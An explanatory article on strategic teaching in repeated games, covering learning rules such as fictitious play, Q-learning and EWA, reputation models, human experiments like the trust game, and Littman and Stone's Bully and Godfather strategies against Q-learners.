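# Strategic teaching among learning AI agents

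## Repeated games, learners and teachers

Strategic teaching means accepting a lower payoff now in order to change a learner's future behaviour to one's own advantage. It can arise whenever two agents interact repeatedly and at least one of them learns from experience, such as two pricing programs in the same market or two firms that bid against each other in a series of auctions. Game theorists and computer scientists both study it, mostly in very small games that the same players repeat. AI research on the subject goes back at least to Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), whose *Partially Controlled Multi Agent Systems* looked at how a designer who controls only some of the agents in a system can use them to influence learning agents among the rest.

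*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates the idea with a simple two-by-two game. One player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always earns the row player 1 more than Up: 2 instead of 1 if the column player chooses Left, and 4 instead of 3 if the column player chooses Right. If the game is played once, the row player chooses Down, the column player anticipates this and chooses Left, and they earn 2 and 1. But suppose the same two people play a thousand times, and the column player pays attention. If the row player keeps choosing Up, giving up 1 per round, the column player will eventually notice that Right earns 2 while Left earns nothing, and will switch. From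 then on the row player earns 3 per round instead of 2, and the column player earns 2 instead of 1. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching cannot be separated in a setting with several agents.

The column player here is a *learner*, an agent that changes its behaviour in response to what it has observed or earned, without planning how its actions will change what others do. The row player is a *teacher*, who chooses actions partly for their effect on what the learner will do later. Other papers call the teacher an optimizer, a leader, a shaper or a meta-agent.

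### Best response, equilibrium and commitment

In a *repeated game*, the same players play one game, called the stage game, over and over. A strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the history so far, so even a tiny stage game leads to an enormous number of strategies. Players may care about their average payoff per round, or about a discounted sum in which a payoff *t* rounds away is multiplied by δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1.

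A *best response* is the action or strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given behaviour of the others. The column player's best response is Left against Down and Right against Up, while the row player's is Down in either case. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) state the same condition in terms of beliefs: each player responds as well as possible to what they believe the others will do, and the beliefs are correct. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players can randomise. The only one in the stage game above is Down-Left. Up-Right, where the teaching leads, is not an equilibrium because the row player could get 4 in any single round by switching to Down. The teacher has to forgo that payoff often enough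 for the learner to keep playing Right.

The usual yardstick for "often enough" is *commitment*. Suppose the row player announces a strategy in advance and cannot go back on it, and the column player then chooses a best response. The most that a player can earn by committing this way is the *Stackelberg value*. If the row player commits to a single action in this game, the best choice is Up, which earns 3. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses a more general definition that also allows commitment to a randomised choice, which earns more here. Suppose the row player commits to Down with probability *q*. Left then gives the column player *q* on average, and Right gives 2(1 − *q*), so Right is a best response as long as *q* is at most two thirds. At exactly two thirds the column player is indifferent, and by convention ties are broken in favour of the player who commits,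 so the column player chooses Right. The row player then earns 3 a third of the time and 4 the rest, for an average of 11/3, or about 3.67.

A teacher can obtain the Stackelberg value without announcing its strategy. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* shows that it can play the Stackelberg strategy in every round, because a *no-regret learner* (one whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best single fixed action in hindsight) will settle on the best response to any fixed strategy. But each move in a repeated game also adds to the learner's accumulated experience, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out that a teacher may profit by deliberately steering the learner through states of experience that a constant strategy would never reach. So the Stackelberg value is a benchmark for teaching, and a teacher can earn more than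 that against some learners.

### Three games

Most research on teaching uses a handful of stage games. Three recur throughout, with payoffs from *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001). The games are symmetric, and each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The table lists one player's payoff for each of the four outcomes, followed by each game's pure-strategy equilibria and Stackelberg value.

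| | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Nash equilibria | Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | both defect | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect | 3 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | one cooperates, the other defects | 3.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 3. The learner's best response to any fixed mixture of cooperation and defection is to defect, so the Stackelberg value is no higher than the equilibrium payoff. To get more, the teacher must make its own moves depend on the learner's. The best-known way is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation yields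 3 a round and permanent defection yields 1, but an agent that only considers opponents with fixed behaviour will always defect, as Powers and Shoham (2005) explain in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*.

The **stag hunt**, which Littman and Stone call the assurance game, has two equilibria. Mutual cooperation is *payoff-dominant*, meaning that it pays everyone more. An equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if it is the safer one when a player is unsure what the other will do. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant with these payoffs, because cooperation is the better bet if the other player cooperates more than half the time, and defection is better if they cooperate less. Raising the payoff of 2 slightly makes defection the safer choice, and raising it past 3 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Teaching is easy and harmless in the stag hunt, since the teacher's steady cooperation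 makes cooperation the learner's best response and both end up with 3.

**Chicken** is named after two drivers heading for each other. Cooperating means swerving, and defecting means driving straight on. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and to be the one who drives straight on. If the teacher always defects, the learner gets 1.5 for swerving and 1 for crashing, so it swerves. The teacher then gets 3.5, and the learner gets half of what it would have got from mutual cooperation.

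### How the learners update

The simplest learning rules treat the other player as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem if the other agents hold their behaviour fixed, but not if they are learning too. The assumption of fixed behaviour also fails when the other player is a teacher, and the teacher makes use of this.

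**Fictitious play**, which George Brown introduced in 1951, counts. The learner takes the frequencies of the other player's past actions as an estimate of that player's strategy and plays a best response to the estimate. After an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has shown rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper, the estimate is 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, write the update as a small correction:

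new estimate = old estimate + (latest action − old estimate) / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the number of the round. The correction shrinks as the record grows, so a learner with a long past is slow to teach. Say the row player in the opening game has played Down 100 times and then changes to Up. A fictitious-play learner switches to Right once Up makes up more than a third of the record, and that takes 51 rounds of Up. (Experience-weighted attraction learning, the rule that Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002) extend in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, combines this sort of counting with reinforcement of whatever has paid well.)

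**Q-learning** ignores the other player's strategy and keeps a running estimate of what each of its own actions is worth. The estimate Q(*x*, *i*) is for taking action *i* in state *x*. When the action earns a payoff *r* and leads to state *y*, the learner updates

Q(*x*, *i*) ← (1 − α) Q(*x*, *i*) + α (*r* + γ max Q(*y*, *i*′))

where the maximum runs over the next actions *i*′. The learning rate α sets how fast new experience displaces old, and γ is the weight on future payoffs. Mostly the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries one at random, so that it can find out if something it had written off has improved. Much depends on what counts as a state. A learner whose state includes its own last move can discover that a defection brings punishment one round later. A learner with no state cannot connect the two.

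**Multiplicative weights** is the standard no-regret algorithm. It keeps a weight for each action and, after every round, multiplies that weight by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have earned, typically e^(η*u*) for a payoff *u* and a small step size η. It then picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. In the opening game, the relative probabilities of Left and Right depend on twice the number of Ups minus the number of Downs, the same tally that fictitious play uses. Multiplicative weights shifts these probabilities gradually as the tally changes, whereas fictitious play switches from one action to the other all at once.

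**Policy gradient** methods, which train neural-network agents, adjust a policy's parameters in small steps in the direction that would have raised the expected payoff against the others' current behaviour. If the column player goes Right with probability *y* and the row player goes Up with probability *p*, the column player's payoff rises with *y* at the rate 3*p* − 1, so each update pushes towards Right whenever *p* exceeds one third. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to recent play rather than the whole record. A hundred old rounds of Down have no direct weight in the update, but they still affect learning, because a policy they have pushed close to always playing Left is slow to change under the usual parametrisations.

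**In-context learning** is adaptation by a sequence model, such as a language model, to what is in its input, with no change to its weights. In a repeated game, the record of earlier rounds is in the prompt, and the model's next move depends on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching curriculum, distinguishes static agents, whose training ends before deployment, from agents that keep learning in deployment. A language model with frozen weights is static by this definition, but it can still be taught within a conversation, and what it learns lasts only as long as the record stays in the input. In-context learning has no update formula, so the only way to find out how a model will respond to ten rounds of Up is to test it.

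### When teaching can work

Sacrificing immediate payoff to teach a learner makes sense only if the learner responds to what it observes, the teacher can predict that response, and the teacher gives enough weight to later rounds.

If the learner does not respond, the teacher gains nothing from the sacrifice. A row player who keeps playing Up against a column player who always plays Left earns 1 per round instead of 2. The learner does not need to see the teacher's actions to respond. A Q-learner that observes only its own payoffs will still learn that Right has become more rewarding.

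Prediction is hard because the teacher often has to work out what kind of learner it is facing during the game. Powers and Shoham note that if an opponent's behaviour may depend in any way on the entire history, the teacher can learn nothing usable about it from one repeated game, since each history occurs only once. They therefore restrict attention to opponents who look back a fixed number of rounds. Even then, testing an opponent can do lasting damage. Their example is an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who may cooperate unconditionally or may cooperate only until the first defection and then defect for good. The teacher can tell the two apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation if the opponent is the second kind.

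Teaching the fictitious-play learner that has seen 100 rounds of Down takes 51 rounds. The teacher loses 1 in each of those rounds and gains 1 in every round after that, so without discounting it breaks even after 102 rounds. With a discount factor δ, a teacher who keeps playing Up comes out ahead only if δ^51 is more than one half, which requires a δ of about 0.987. If the learner had seen only 10 rounds of Down, teaching it would take 6 rounds and a δ of about 0.89 would be enough.

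The teacher must also expect to meet the same learner again. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, contrast a fixed pair of players with a large population whose members meet at random and anonymously. In the population, a player still affects what today's opponent does tomorrow, but another player gets the benefit. Playing for the current round alone is then close to optimal, so players have little reason to teach. They add that, for any given population, a player who is patient enough may still have reason to look further ahead.

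### Talk, signals and tampering

Teaching is different from talking. Before a single round of the opening game, the row player wants the column player to expect Up so that it can play Down and get 4, which means a promise to play Up has little credibility. Repeated play of Up is more credible because the row player gives up some payoff each time and the learner's own payoffs reflect the move. Teaching can also happen where talk is impossible or illegal. Littman and Stone start from the US spectrum auctions, where explicit communication between bidders is illegal collusion, but bidders have still threatened one another with retaliation through their bids. With language models, the boundary between teaching and talking is less clear, since messages and moves can arrive in the same input and either may change what the model does next.

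**Signalling a fixed type** is closer to teaching, and the two can look identical to an observer. A signaller has a hidden, fixed trait, such as always playing Up, and the other player infers it by asking what type of player would find it worthwhile to act that way. This inference requires a theory of the signaller's motives. A learner that counts actions or averages its own payoffs works without such a theory.

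An attacker who **tampers with training data** interferes with learning from outside the game, for example by falsifying the record of play or altering the learner's rewards. A teacher only makes moves that the game allows, and it receives the payoffs from those moves, which the learner records accurately. When a developer trains an agent on logs of its own encounters, a teacher's moves become training data, but the logs describe what really happened, and the learner's mistake is in what it expects to happen next.

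## Economic models of strategic teaching and the evidence from people

Economists came to strategic teaching through the theory of reputation. In the standard model, one patient player meets a series of opponents who each play a single round, know what happened in earlier rounds, and try to work out what kind of player they face. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) suppose that the opponents assign some probability, however small, to the patient player being a "committed type" who always plays the single action it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg prove that the patient player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium then exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg value for a single action as the discount factor approaches 1.

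### How a reputation builds up

The proof is short, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a version that works well with the two-by-two game of Up, Down, Left and Right. The row player would like to commit to Up, which earns 3 a round, and a column player chooses Left only if they think Up has a probability of one third or less. Say that the column players start with a 1 per cent belief that the row player is committed to Up, and that the row player does in fact play Up every time. After each round, Bayes' rule gives

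new belief in the committed type = old belief / probability the column player had given to Up

In any round where the column player chose Left, that probability was at most one third, so the belief at least triples. A belief that starts at 1 per cent can triple only four times, to 3, 9, 27 and 81 per cent, before another tripling would take it above 100. The row player therefore meets Left at most four times, whenever those rounds occur. In general, if the initial belief is μ and the opponents best-respond to the commitment action whenever they give it a probability of at least *q*, they can fail to do so at most log μ / log *q* times. In this game, an initial belief of one in a million allows at most twelve rounds of Left. With a discount factor of 0.99, the row player's average payoff is at least 2.92 when the initial belief is 1 per cent and at least 2.77 when it is one in a million.

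Since the row player can always follow this plan, no equilibrium can give it less. The column players have to come to expect Up, but they never have to believe that they are facing a committed type. The result also holds whatever other committed types they consider possible. The same two economists later extended it to commitment to a randomised choice, which brings the row player close to the 11/3 it could earn by mixing Up and Down.

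The bound gives little information about how long a reputation lasts. Wolitzky describes a result of Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) that reputations eventually disappear in games where opponents see only a noisy signal of each move. Once opponents are nearly sure that the row player will play Up, they attribute a single bad signal to noise, so the row player can profitably play Down. It does this repeatedly, which eventually destroys the reputation. The row player's average payoff can still be high because it depends mostly on the early rounds.

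Patient opponents are a bigger problem. An opponent who plays every round may suspect that the row player will play Up only until it sees Right and then switch to a punishment. If the opponent never tries Right, it can't rule this out, however many times the row player chooses Up. When both players are equally patient and each might be committed, they can do badly even in a game with no conflict of interest. Cripps and Thomas (1997) study a game in which both players get 1 if they both choose a certain action and nothing otherwise. If commitment is unlikely enough and the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing.

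### Opponents who merely learn

A learner doesn't have this suspicion, because it doesn't reason about how the teacher will respond. Nor does it need to believe that the teacher might be a committed type. A patient player also earns the Stackelberg payoff against fictitious play and no-regret algorithms by repeating the commitment action. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) points out that the learner's ignorance of the teacher's payoffs plays the same role as uncertainty about types in the reputation model.

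The two kinds of learner differ in how long they take to teach, though. A Bayesian opponent can be surprised only a few times, even if it initially gave commitment a tiny probability. A fictitious-play learner becomes harder to teach in proportion to the number of rounds it has seen, so one that had seen 1,000 rounds of Down would need 501 rounds of Up before it changed its response.

So far the teacher has benefited from its own lessons, but when players are matched at random in a large population, the benefit normally goes to someone else. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, asks whether one rational player among many who learn from their own encounters still does best by playing only for the current round. Sometimes it does better by teaching, because a learner it has influenced goes on to influence others, and the new behaviour can spread until the rational player's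 later opponents play in ways that benefit it.

In two-by-two games, Ellison finds that contagion favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 2.5 makes defection risk-dominant, because cooperation is then the better bet only against opponents who cooperate more than two thirds of the time. A learner turns to defection once a third of its encounters have been with defectors, but turns to cooperation only once two thirds have been with cooperators. It is therefore harder to lead the population to cooperation than to defection, even though everyone gets a higher payoff when all cooperate.

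### How a forecaster becomes a teacher

To find out whether people really teach, Camerer and colleagues built a model with a mixture of adaptive learners and sophisticated players that they could fit to data from experiments.

The adaptive learners use experience-weighted attraction learning, or EWA. Each action *j* has an attraction A, a score that the learner updates after round *t*:

A_j(*t*) = [φ N(*t* − 1) A_j(*t* − 1) + *w*_j π_j(*t*)] / N(*t*)

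N(*t*) = φ(1 − κ) N(*t* − 1) + 1

Here π_j(*t*) is the payoff that action *j* earned, or would have earned, against what the others did. The weight *w*_j is 1 for the action the learner chose and a number *w* between 0 and 1 for the rest, so *w* measures how much attention the learner pays to payoffs from actions it didn't choose. The parameter φ controls how fast old experience fades. N measures how much experience the score reflects, and κ determines whether scores behave like averages (κ = 0) or like running totals (κ = 1).

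The learner then chooses by the logit rule, which gives action *j* the probability

P_j(*t* + 1) = e^(λA_j(*t*)) / Σ_k e^(λA_k(*t*))

The learner chooses at random when λ is zero and nearly always takes the action with the highest score when λ is large. Several familiar rules are special cases. Setting *w* to 0 gives plain reinforcement of the actions the learner has tried. With *w* = 1, φ = 1 and κ = 0, the scores are the expected payoffs used in fictitious play, and changing κ to 1 gives multiplicative weights.

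The researchers estimate the share of players who are sophisticated. A sophisticated player knows how the adaptive learners update and believes that some share of the other players are also sophisticated. It uses this to work out how likely each of the others' moves is, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, again with some noise.

This player only forecasts, but it becomes a teacher if it also cares about later rounds. It then evaluates whole plans for the rest of the game instead of single actions. For each plan, it simulates the learners' updating rule to predict their responses and adds up its own payoffs, multiplying a payoff *k* rounds ahead by δ^k. It chooses the plan with the highest total. If δ is zero, the player still foresees exactly how its actions will affect the learners, but gives those effects no weight in its choice.

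### The trust game

Camerer and colleagues apply the model to experiments with a repeated trust game. One borrower plays eight rounds, each with a different lender, and the lenders know what happened in earlier rounds.

| | Lender's payoff | Borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, then repayment | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, then default | −100 | 150 |

If the lender expects repayment with probability *p*, a loan is worth 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which exceeds 10 when *p* is above 110/140, or about 0.79. In a single round, the borrower would default, so the lender would refuse.

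Now suppose the lenders are adaptive learners who score each option by its average payoff (*w* = 1, φ = 1, κ = 0), with λ = 0.1 and no prior experience. After four repayments, lending scores 40 and refusing scores 10, so the next lender lends with probability 0.95. A default in round five lowers the score for lending to 12 and the probability to 0.55. A second default lowers the probability to 0.16.

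In the simplest case, one default ends all lending. A borrower who defaults in the first round then gets 150, plus 10 in each of the other seven rounds, for a total of 220. One who repays seven times and defaults in the eighth round gets 7 × 60 + 150 = 570. Each time borrowers repay, they give up 90 in that round to get the next loan.

Whether the borrower makes that sacrifice depends on δ. In the seventh round, defaulting gains 90 immediately, while repaying keeps open a last loan worth 150 instead of 10. The borrower should therefore repay if 140δ is more than 90, which means δ must be above about 0.64. With these payoffs, the threshold is the same in every earlier round. A borrower with a δ of 0.6 defaults on the first loan and one with a δ of 0.7 repays seven times, though both forecast the lenders' behavior equally well.

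The usual explanation of such behaviour is the reputation model. In the experiments, some borrowers have different payoffs that make repayment the better choice in any round, and lenders don't know which kind they are facing. An ordinary borrower repays to pass for one of these. In the teaching model, lenders can ignore borrowers' types and lend if lending has been profitable.

A borrower can teach lenders only if somebody makes a loan. While lenders refuse, a borrower who would always repay looks the same as one who would always default. Levine and Fudenberg note that their bound needs modifying for this reason when the players don't move simultaneously. The same problem helps explain why a default harms the borrower so much, since lenders who have stopped lending get no new evidence.

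### What people do

The model with sophisticated players describes and predicts behaviour better than EWA alone in the experiments that Camerer and colleagues examine. In the trust game, the version with teaching also predicts better than the reputation model, even after Camerer and colleagues extend it to allow for noisy choices.

Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, repeat the test with a simpler, one-parameter learning rule. They use 28 sessions of trust games and entry games, in which an established firm tries to keep competitors out. Their model fits much better than standard equilibrium models. Part of this advantage is automatic, because their model includes the equilibrium models as special cases and so cannot fit the same data worse. They estimate that most long-run players are sophisticated and that short-run players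 become more sophisticated with experience, which suggests that people learn to anticipate strategic teaching after being taught a few times.

Players may also teach in guessing games, though these are a less promising place to look for it. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as 0.7, wins. Guesses fall from round to round as players learn, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. Yet a few players, called "spoilers", pick very high numbers that can't win, which could be an attempt to teach. If six people say 20 and a seventh says 100, the winning target is 22, instead of the 14 it would be if all seven said 20. The learners then aim higher in the next round, and a player who expects this can undercut them. But boredom or frustration would produce the same high numbers, and it is hard to tell from the guesses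 alone which explanation is right.

Coordination experiments provide stronger evidence, because they vary whether a player would benefit from teaching. Camerer and colleagues cite a comparison between fixed pairs and players who change partners every round. Of 14 fixed pairs, 12 reached the efficient outcome, while the re-matched players did not. An EWA learner's choices don't depend on who its next partner will be, so the learning rule by itself doesn't explain the difference. Teaching could explain it, because a teacher has reason to keep choosing high only if the same partner will be there to respond in later rounds. But players in fixed pairs also have an easier time learning, since they track one partner's behaviour instead of many, so teaching may not explain the whole difference.

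Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, find that only some players become teachers, who try to change what their opponent expects in order to reach an outcome they prefer. Pairs with a teacher seem to reach Nash equilibrium more easily. However, Schipper points out that in both games in the experiment, the pure-strategy equilibrium was also the Stackelberg outcome, so the teachers had no reason to lead anyone away from it. Hyndman and colleagues conclude, from their own and others' data, that what players try to teach depends on the game and that their willingness to teach depends on the incentives.

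Some people learn to lead the other player away from equilibrium when doing so is profitable. Schipper describes an experiment by Duersch, Kolb, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) in which people competed against a computer in a two-firm market by choosing how much to produce. The price was 109 minus total output (or zero if negative), and each unit cost 1 to make. The computer always chose the best response to the person's previous output. In equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. A person who keeps producing 54 units, the Stackelberg quantity, drives the computer down to 27 and earns 1,458.

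One participant did better than that with a repeating cycle of four quantities, and the cycle was very close to the best possible strategy. To see how a cycle can beat commitment, take outputs of 108, 70, 54 and 42:

| Person's output | Computer's output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market costs the person 108 and drives the computer out completely. The person then has one round as a monopolist and two more good rounds while the computer returns to the market. The average is 1,520. A computer that averaged over the whole past would be much harder to manipulate this way, because one extreme round would hardly change its estimate.

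Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) found that people playing against other people were similarly willing to give up some immediate payoff to change what their opponent would do later. In their smaller version of the market game, with three quantities for each firm, players used this strategy to reach the outcome that favoured them.

### More players and a known end

Adding a third player makes teaching harder for three reasons. First, the teacher's moves are a smaller part of what each learner sees. In the guessing game, a jump from 20 to 100 raises the average by 40 in a pair, by about 27 in a group of three and by about 11 in a group of seven. Second, learners also respond to each other. If everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, a teacher who works hard gives the others no reason to follow as long as one of them still makes little effort. Third, the teacher alone bears the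 loss from teaching while others share the benefit, so when two players both want a third to learn something, each would rather the other did the teaching.

When players know which round is last, the reason to teach disappears as that round approaches. A teacher with 90 rounds left shouldn't start a lesson that takes 102 rounds to make up for its losses. In the trust game, the borrower has no reputation to protect in round eight, the final round. Lenders who have watched several borrowers play all eight rounds can learn this and stop making that last loan, which makes round seven effectively the last.

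If everyone reasons this through from the start, teaching can disappear. Wolitzky illustrates this with the chain-store game, in which an incumbent firm meets a fixed number of possible competitors in turn. Fighting a competitor costs the incumbent 1, accommodating costs nothing, and deterring the competitor earns more than 1. The incumbent will not fight the last competitor, since there is no later competitor to deter, so the last one enters. Fighting the one before would therefore deter nobody, so that one enters too, and so on back to the first. Reinhard Selten called this a paradox in 1978, because it is hard to believe that the 101st competitor would enter after watching the incumbent fight the first hundred.

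Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the incumbent's behavior is enough to prevent the collapse. If competitors think there is some chance that the incumbent always fights, they stay out until a fixed number of rounds before the end. That number depends on how likely they think this is, not on the length of the game, so in a game of a thousand rounds they stay out for nearly all of them. The same argument supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if each player might be committed to tit-for-tat.

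### Which learning rules survive a teacher

If learners are open to teaching, why would anyone keep using a simple learning rule? Schipper studies *uncoupled* rules, which use the learner's own payoffs and everyone's past moves but not the other player's payoffs. Some of the many such rules lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game that has a pure-strategy one, if all players use them. Schipper shows that a player facing one of these rules does better by teaching.

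The counterexample uses the same two-firm market, with profits divided by a hundred and rounded. Rowena chooses a standard or large output, and Colin chooses a small or standard one. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

| | Small | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Large** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Standard output is always better for Rowena, and Colin's best response to it is also standard output, so both earn 13 in equilibrium. If only Rowena's payoffs from large output change, from 15 and 9 to 17 and 14, large output becomes her better choice. Colin's best response is then small output, and that is the new equilibrium. Colin's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule he can tell the games apart only by watching what Rowena does. If she plays the first game as she would play the second, a rule that always finds the equilibrium of the second game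 must lead Colin to choose small output. She then earns 15 and he earns 7, instead of 13 each.

The argument works for nearly every game with an equilibrium in single actions, because the teacher can always act as if its payoffs made the Stackelberg action the obvious choice. Averaged over all such games, a teacher can secure at least its Stackelberg payoff, which is strictly more than it would get by using the learning rule itself. Schipper concludes that no uncoupled rule that always finds equilibrium can be a best response to itself when players choose their learning rules. Teachers could also invade a population that used such a rule. The result still holds within two-by-two games and other classes of games in which learning usually behaves well.

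A teacher can even profit from a learner whose interests are nearly opposed to its own. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose Rowena instead wins 2 when they match on heads, but Colin doesn't know this. If her play lets him learn it, he will show heads less often, and she will average 0.2. If she keeps playing as though the prize were 1, she will average 0.25.

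Such rules are safe in two kinds of game. In the first, each player can find the right action without knowing anything about the opponent, by discarding any action that is never better and sometimes worse than another. In the second, one outcome is best for both players, so the teacher has nothing to gain by leading a learner away from it. The learning rule must still search for that particular equilibrium, not just any equilibrium.

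Outside these cases, Schipper sees some promise in imitation. A player who copies whoever earned the most in the last round has to see the other's payoff, so the rule is not uncoupled, and it doesn't always lead to equilibrium. But it is surprisingly hard to manipulate. In the market game, an imitator that occasionally makes random changes can even earn more than an opponent who best-responds to the last round. The firm with the larger output earns more whenever the price is above cost, so copying pushes the imitator's output up, and the best responder cuts its own output in response.

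## Leading a simple learner by stubbornness, threats and extortion

A teacher can lead a simple learner with a simple plan. In their 2001 experiments, Littman and Stone led Q-learners with two short rules. Under Bully, the teacher picks one action and never changes it. Under Godfather, it offers the learner a deal and punishes any breach. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) added a subtler method, extortion, which makes cooperation the learner's best option but leaves the teacher with most of the gain.

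### Bully

A Bully teacher works out the learner's best response to each action the teacher could take, and the teacher's resulting payoff. It picks the action with the highest payoff and plays it in every round. Stone and Littman illustrate this with a small game in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*. The teacher picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
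|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

Bottom never gives the teacher less than Top, and it gives more if the learner chooses Left or Right. But the learner's best response to Bottom is Middle, which gives the teacher 2, while its best response to Top is Right, which gives the teacher 6. Bully therefore always plays Top.

Bully aims for the Stackelberg value of committing to a single action, but assumes that a learner with several equally good responses will choose the one worst for Bully. It always cooperates in the stag hunt and always defects in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

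### Godfather

If the learner's payoff in the top-left cell rises from 2 to 4, the learner answers Top with Left. Top then earns the teacher only 1, so Bully can earn at most 2, by playing Bottom. Both players would prefer Top-Right, where the teacher earns 6 and the learner earns 3, but no fixed action or random mixture of actions makes Right the learner's best response.

Godfather can reach this outcome with a threat. It starts from each player's *security level*, the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Here that is 2 for the teacher and about 2.71 for the learner. Godfather looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, such as Top-Right. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and after every round in which the learner played the other half. After any other round, it plays whatever limits the learner to its security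 level.

One round of punishment isn't always enough. In this game, the learner can break the deal by choosing Left for a payoff of 4, return to Right during the punishment for about 2.57 on average, and then repeat. That averages 3.29 per round, more than the 3 it gets from keeping the deal. The learner gains 1 by breaking the deal and loses only about 0.29 in each round at its security level, so the teacher would have to punish for four rounds to remove the incentive.

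In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat, and one round of punishment is enough to make defection unprofitable. A learner that defects once and then cooperates gets 5 and 0 over the two rounds, instead of 3 and 3.

### What the Q-learners learned

Littman and Stone tested both rules on two kinds of Q-learner. One has no memory and keeps a single estimate of what each action is worth. The other remembers its own last action and keeps separate estimates for each possible last action. Both choose at random in one round out of ten. Each game lasted 30,000 rounds. The table lists what each learner's partner earned, averaged over the last 5,000 rounds and over 100 runs.

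| Game | Learner | Partner: a copy of the learner | Partner: Bully | Partner: Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | No memory | 1.43 | 2.85 | 1.39 |
| Stag hunt | Remembers last action | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No memory | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Remembers last action | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | No memory | 2.45 | 3.38 | 2.85 |
| Chicken | Remembers last action | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

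In the stag hunt, two memoryless learners usually get stuck in mutual defection. Their average of 1.43 and the wide spread between runs are consistent with about a quarter of the runs settling on mutual cooperation and the rest on mutual defection. Because Bully cooperates steadily, the learner defects only by accident, in about 5 per cent of rounds, which is why Bully averages 2.85 rather than a perfect 3. The learner averages slightly more, about 2.95, because it gets 2 in those rounds while Bully gets nothing.

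Stubbornness does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where Bully defects and the learner defects in return. Godfather does much better, but only if the learner remembers its last action and can therefore connect the punishment with the defection that preceded it. A learner without memory attributes the punishment to whatever action it is taking when it is punished.

In chicken, though, Godfather earns 2.85 against the memoryless learner, which must therefore be cooperating most of the time. From a preliminary look at the runs, Littman and Stone think that the learner goes through a cycle lasting a few dozen rounds. It cooperates for a while, then tries defecting and does well at first. Once it has been punished enough to lower its estimate of the value of defecting, it goes back to cooperating.

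In chicken, Bully earns more than it does in the other two games, and the learner gets less than half as much as Bully. More generally, Crandall and Goodrich show in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (2011) that Bully can earn its player more than the player would get under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair and efficient compromise.

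### When there is nobody to lead

Both rules are designed for an opponent that adapts. Two Bullies in chicken crash in every round and earn 1 each, whereas two Godfathers cooperate and earn 3 each. The player who gives way first does worse, so each has a reason to appear unable to learn.

Two teachers can also fail by trying to teach different outcomes. Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, propose that an agent should try to teach first and switch to following if the other player doesn't respond. They also describe a game in which teaching is impossible. The row player earns 1 for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and nothing otherwise. The column player earns nothing in any cell, so the row player can neither reward nor threaten it. The row player's best option is to choose at random, which guarantees an average of one half,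 and watch for habits it can respond to.

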